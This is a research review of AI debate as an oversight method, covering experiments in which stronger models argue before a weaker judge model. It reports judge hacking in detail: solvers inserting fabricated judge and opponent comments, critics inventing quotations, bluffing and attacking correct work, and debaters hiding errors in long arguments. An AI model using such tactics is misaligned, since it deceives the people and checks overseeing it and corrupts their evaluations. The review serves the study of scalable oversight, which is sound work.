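The honest debater could have settled these debates by pointing to the faulty step, but couldn't find it either. Making both debaters more capable might not solve the problem, because the dishonest one could then build a more complicated argument.

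Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In the comments on their report, one reader suggested that the honest debater should argue that the opponent's case has a suspicious structure. The reply was that the expert may be unable to explain to the judge what makes it suspicious.

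Another reader proposed that both debaters first write out their full arguments, so that each could quote contradictions or unsupported claims in the other's. One of the researchers agreed that this would work and said it was close to how they would run debates in practice. But it works only when the arguments are short enough to write out, and the researchers had hoped debate would let people judge arguments far longer than that.

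The newer experiments with human judges don't test whether a debater can hide an error among dozens of steps. A debater who writes at most 300 words about whether supersonic aircraft existed has little room to do that. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The protocol relies on the assumption that small changes in those probabilities don't change the final answer. An argument with many steps may not meet that condition if it fails when any one step is slightly less certain.

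## Training debaters when the judge sees the whole problem

Debate was first proposed as a training method, but most experiments so far have tested models that had not been trained to debate. A judge's accuracy before this training is weak evidence of how well the method works, because training changes the answers the judge has to assess.

### How training can spoil an accurate reward

Suppose a model answers 1,000 mathematics problems and gets 700 right. The judge accepts all the right answers and rejects nearly all the wrong ones, but it accepts any answer that claims to follow from a famous theorem. Ten of the 300 wrong answers happen to make this claim. The judge is right 99% of the time, and the average reward is 0.71.

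Now a developer trains the model on these verdicts. On problems the model can't solve, claiming a theorem is the only way to earn a reward, so the claim becomes more common until all 300 wrong answers contain it. By then, the average reward has risen to 1 and the judge's accuracy has fallen to 70%, but the model solves no more problems than before. The judge would have scored excellently if tested on the untrained model's answers.

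Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization will find flaws like this in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. An opponent might help because it isn't fixed, so as one model learns a trick, the other can learn to point it out. Arnesen and colleagues had already trained debaters against each other, but those debates were about stories that the judge couldn't read.

When debate is used for training, measuring the accuracy of the opening answer matters more than measuring the judge's accuracy, because the developer keeps only the opening answer. Kenton and colleagues would even accept a critic that lies, as long as the answers improve. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

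### The mathematics debates

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported a training experiment in which the judge saw the whole problem. A model solved competition-style mathematics problems, a copy of it criticised each solution, and the judge's votes divided the reward between them, as described earlier. Both sides reasoned privately before writing, and the judge never saw that reasoning. The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge ruled only on whether the final answer was correct and stayed fixed while the other model was trained.

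The solver and critic started as a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the validation problems. The solver and critic's model started slightly below this but soon overtook the judge, so the capability gap developed during training. None of the models could run code, and the critic had no reference solution, so it could give the judge only its reasoning and the mathematics it remembered.

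For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with the judge but no critic, and with an answer key in place of the judge. They held out half of the problems for validation.

| Source of the training reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.74% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.30% |

The gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

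In absolute terms, the critic contributed about one extra problem in every 47. Its share of the gap is also uncertain, because the whole gap is less than five points and its upper end comes from a single run. If that run's score were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the same improvement would be 66% of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they say this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

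Comparing peak accuracies also makes training without a critic look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers could find the peaks only by using the true answers. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising, and a developer with no answer key would have seen only the rising reward. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. That stability matters more than the two extra points to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

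### Whether the verdicts stay informative

To follow the judge's performance during training, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It sorts verdicts into four groups: right answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and right answers rejected (FN). Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The result is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Here is an invented example with 100 answers at two points in training:

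| | Right accepted | Right rejected | Wrong accepted | Wrong rejected | Average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 54 | 6 | 10 | 30 | 0.64 | 84% | 0.66 |
| Late | 68 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 0.92 | 74% | 0.29 |

The solver now gets 70 answers right, up from 60, and the reward has risen much further. But the judge now accepts 80% of the wrong answers, up from 25%. Its MCC falls by more than half, while its accuracy falls by only ten points because most answers are right and it accepts nearly all of those. MCC would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject right answers, so it can reveal judge hacking by either side.

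In the experiment, MCC fell steadily when the solver trained without a critic, but stayed stable for much longer with one. MCC can fall even when the solver isn't exploiting the judge, because a better solver's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. That can't explain the later decline without a critic, because the solver was getting worse by then.

The transcripts support the same conclusion. The solver that trained without a critic learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

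In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile, in order, at various times during the day. The secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible in the afternoon if all we know at lunch is that letter 8 is finished. The solver noticed that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might remain and answered 2⁷ = 128, the number of such subsets. It also invented remarks in which the opponent found no flaws and the judge called the logic clean. The actual judge accepted the answer.

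The solver wrongly assumed that letter 9 arrives straight after lunch. The secretary may have typed it already, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 1 places for letter 9 in the order, plus the case in which it is already done. Adding up *k* + 2 over all 128 subsets of those seven letters gives 704. A critic could have exposed the mistake by asking when letter 9 arrived.

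In a debate from a later run, the solver found a minimum by assuming that a certain sum could be as low as about 3.62. The critic replied in one paragraph that at this value the relevant equation has only one real root, while the problem requires three positive numbers. The judge reworked the algebra, agreed, and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic made up an objection to a correct solution to a logarithm problem, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

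### Critics that hack the judge

Training also taught the critic to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour whichever side wrote more. Word limits stopped this, but they may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players.

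The limits didn't produce an honest critic either. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it almost always attacked the solution, because it earned a reward only when the solution was rejected. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, but others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It also used capital letters and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

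The researchers also tested whether the critic could learn to convey the truth as well as recognise it. They froze the solver and used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict. This agrees with the view of Elasky and colleagues that a critic's better judgement helps only if the judge uses it well.

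The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, and the solver hacked it faster. Adding a critic slowed this down, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. The solver trained with the weakened judge, a critic and a reply was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critic. The solver's reply had made no difference with the normal judge, so extra rounds may matter more when the judge can't solve the problem alone.

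But the arguments in these debates were poor. The critic regularly invented quotations from the solution, and the solver answered with accusations in bold type. The judge's verdicts improved anyway, and the researchers don't know why.

The result comes only from mathematics problems, and these are proprietary, so other groups can't repeat the experiment exactly. The researchers could measure hacking because the problems had an answer key, but developers would mainly want debate for work that has no key, such as open-ended research. Mathematics may also have made the judge's task harder. The verdict depended only on the final answer, so after a critic exposed a bad step, the judge might still have had to solve the problem to find out whether the answer was right.

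### Better answers from a worse judge

A smaller experiment also found that debate training improved answers, but the judge got worse. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to problems from MATH, a public set of competition questions. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. It ruled after one critique in the short version of the debate, while in the longer version the proposer replied to the critique and the critic responded before the ruling.

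On held-out problems, both versions produced more accurate proposals than training with the judge alone, but less accurate ones than training on the true answers. In the longer version, however, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to call every proposal inadequate. It also learned to agree with the proposal in its first critique and then denounce it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

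A model can learn from a judge that rejects most of its correct work, probably because reinforcement learning depends on how attempts at the same problem compare. Wells and colleagues ran each debate eight times and subtracted the group's average reward from each result. Suppose four of the eight proposals are right, and the judge accepts right ones 30% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2. Right proposals score 0.1 above it on average and wrong ones 0.1 below, so training still favours the right ones. A lenient judge that accepted 90% of right proposals and 70% of wrong ones would produce the same difference.

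This works only while the difference lasts. If a critic can make the judge reject every attempt, all eight get no reward and the proposer has nothing to learn from. That may have happened when Kenton and colleagues left out the word limits.

Wells and colleagues describe their results as an illustration. The curves come from a single random seed, and they had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the single-player baseline prompts. They also had no control with a fixed critic, so they can't say whether training the critic helped. When they used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, its verdicts were almost perfect at the start of training, and debate no longer stood out from the other methods.

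### Selecting answers instead of training

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested whether the critic needs to improve at all. Because training is expensive, the team imitated it by generating many outputs and keeping those the judge scored highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The longer version added 20 replies to each critique and cost about $500 a question.

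In best-of-*n* selection, one draws *n* outputs from the pool, with replacement, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the pool contains *N* outputs and *r* is an output's rank, counting up from the worst, the chance of ending up with that output is

(*r* ÷ *N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1) ÷ *N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the top-scoring solution is selected about 18% of the time, versus 2% for a random pick. A larger *n* simulates stronger training. For the critic, the ranking is reversed, so selection favours the critique that lowers the solution's score the most. The researchers could therefore apply selection to the solver, the critic or both.

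The experiments used 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong, covering programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered "yes" or "no" without writing out any reasoning. Selecting solutions with this judge alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On programming, it lowered accuracy while raising the judge's approval, so judge hacking occurred without any training.

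Adding a critic removed this effect on programming, and a reply from the solver raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles. Giving the solver an equal amount of extra thinking instead worked less well on those two tasks. On the Lean proofs, extra thinking worked better than debate, and the reply lowered accuracy.

Selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference to accuracy on any task. A follow-up comment under the post suggests that additional critiques help mainly through averaging. Averaging a solution's scores across several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while looking for the single most damaging critique added little except on programming with replies. Much of the benefit may therefore come from collecting several opinions, as in majority voting.

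The confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a small benefit from a better critic, and on some questions the benefit was clear. In one programming task, a walker starts at the centre of a small network and moves at random until it has visited every point. The solver's program used a guessed formula for the average number of moves. In a weak critique, the critic tried several cases and concluded that the formula fitted them, which left the judge slightly in favour of the program. In a stronger critique, the critic used a network with two end points joined to the centre and said that the correct average was 4 moves while the formula gave 6. The judge then rejected the program with near certainty.

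But the critic's figure was wrong too. The walker needs one move to reach the first end and four more on average to reach the other, so the answer is 5. The program did fail on that case, and the judge reached the right verdict, but it relied on a faulty calculation that it had no opportunity to check. A critic who confidently gave a false number could presumably have led the judge to reject a correct program.

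### Why the experiments disagree

All three experiments showed that a critic can improve the answers when a weak judge sees the whole problem. Their results differ on whether the judge's verdicts are reliable and whether the critic needs training.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
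| Weak judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, one-word verdicts |
| Tasks | Mathematics with room to improve | Mathematics the debater had largely mastered | 28 questions the debater usually failed |
| Length of critique | Up to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Method | Training both roles | Training both roles | Selecting from untrained outputs |
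| Main result | Verdicts stay informative for longer | Answers improve, verdicts deteriorate | Critic helps, optimizing it adds little |

Length limits probably explain much of the first disagreement. The critics that Wells and colleagues trained could write several times as much as those in the other training experiment, and in the version that went wrong they also spoke last. Kenton and colleagues saw similar judge hacking when they removed their length limits. The judges also differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone and initially wrote thousands of words before deciding. When the researchers removed that reasoning, their critic also began to bluff successfully.

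Task difficulty may have contributed. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems it was given before training, and they think this led the other team to limit how much the model could write. If most proposals are right, a critic rewarded only when the judge rejects a proposal can rarely earn that reward by finding real errors. On the harder problems, about a third of the solutions were wrong at the start, so looking for real errors was a more promising strategy. None of the researchers varied difficulty while holding everything else constant, so this is only a plausible explanation.

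The disagreement about training the critic is harder to settle. Kenton and colleagues report that fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and conclude that the two roles must learn together. But they base this on preliminary runs, which they describe in one sentence. In the selection experiment, by contrast, a fixed critic was enough.

Both could be right. Best-of-*n* selection only chooses among solutions the untrained model would already write, and it treats each question separately. A solver in real training can discover a trick that works on thousands of questions, such as a way of writing solutions whose errors a fixed critic always misses. The judge and the fixed critic together are then just another fixed source of reward that the solver can exploit. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that a better critic might matter only once the solver begins exploiting the ordinary one.

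Some models may be too weak to learn to debate at all. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B in prover-estimator debate on questions about long stories. This protocol is designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. The debaters settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and sometimes the estimator didn't output a valid probability. Guan and Hou argue that the model's small size doesn't fully explain these failures, but an experiment with a one-billion-parameter model can't rule out that it does.

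### Training the supervisor on debates

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used debate to train the supervisor, whereas the judges in the two mathematics experiments never learned from the debates they read. Two copies of the stronger model, Qwen-14B, argued for three turns over whether an answer was correct. The researchers then trained the weaker Qwen-7B to predict the true label from the question and the transcript. They trained four of these weak supervisors, each on different debates, and averaged the supervisors' predictions to label new questions. Finally, they trained the stronger model on those labels.

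The "weak model" column below gives the accuracy of a 7B model trained on true labels without debates. This is the lower baseline for the gap recovered, and the accuracy of the strong model trained on true labels is the upper baseline.

| Dataset | Weak model | Strong model, ordinary weak labels | Strong model, debate-assisted labels | Strong model, true labels | Gap recovered, ordinary → debate |
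|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% → 76% |
| Yes-or-no facts (BoolQ) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% → 69% |
| Everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% → 57% |
| Human preferences (AnthropicHH) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% → 70% |

Debate helped on all four datasets, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The percentage of the gap recovered can be misleading, as the human-preference result shows. Debate recovered 70% of the gap there, but the gap was only two points and all the scores were close to guessing. There were two possible labels, and even the model trained on true labels was right only 50.8% of the time.

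Part of the improvement came from averaging four supervisors. Lang and colleagues partly controlled for this by having four supervisors read the same debate, and found that using four different debates worked better. Variety in the arguments seems to have helped, as in the follow-up to the selection experiment.

The arguments could have very little substance. In the paper's sample debate, about whether electromagnets lift scrap iron, the side with the right answer rebuts its opponent mostly by repeating that electromagnets do lift it. A supervisor trained on thousands of such transcripts with true labels can learn which kinds of argument tend to accompany right answers, which the frozen mathematics judge could not do. But the supervisor needs those labels first, and what it learns about one model's arguments may stop being true once that model is trained to win.
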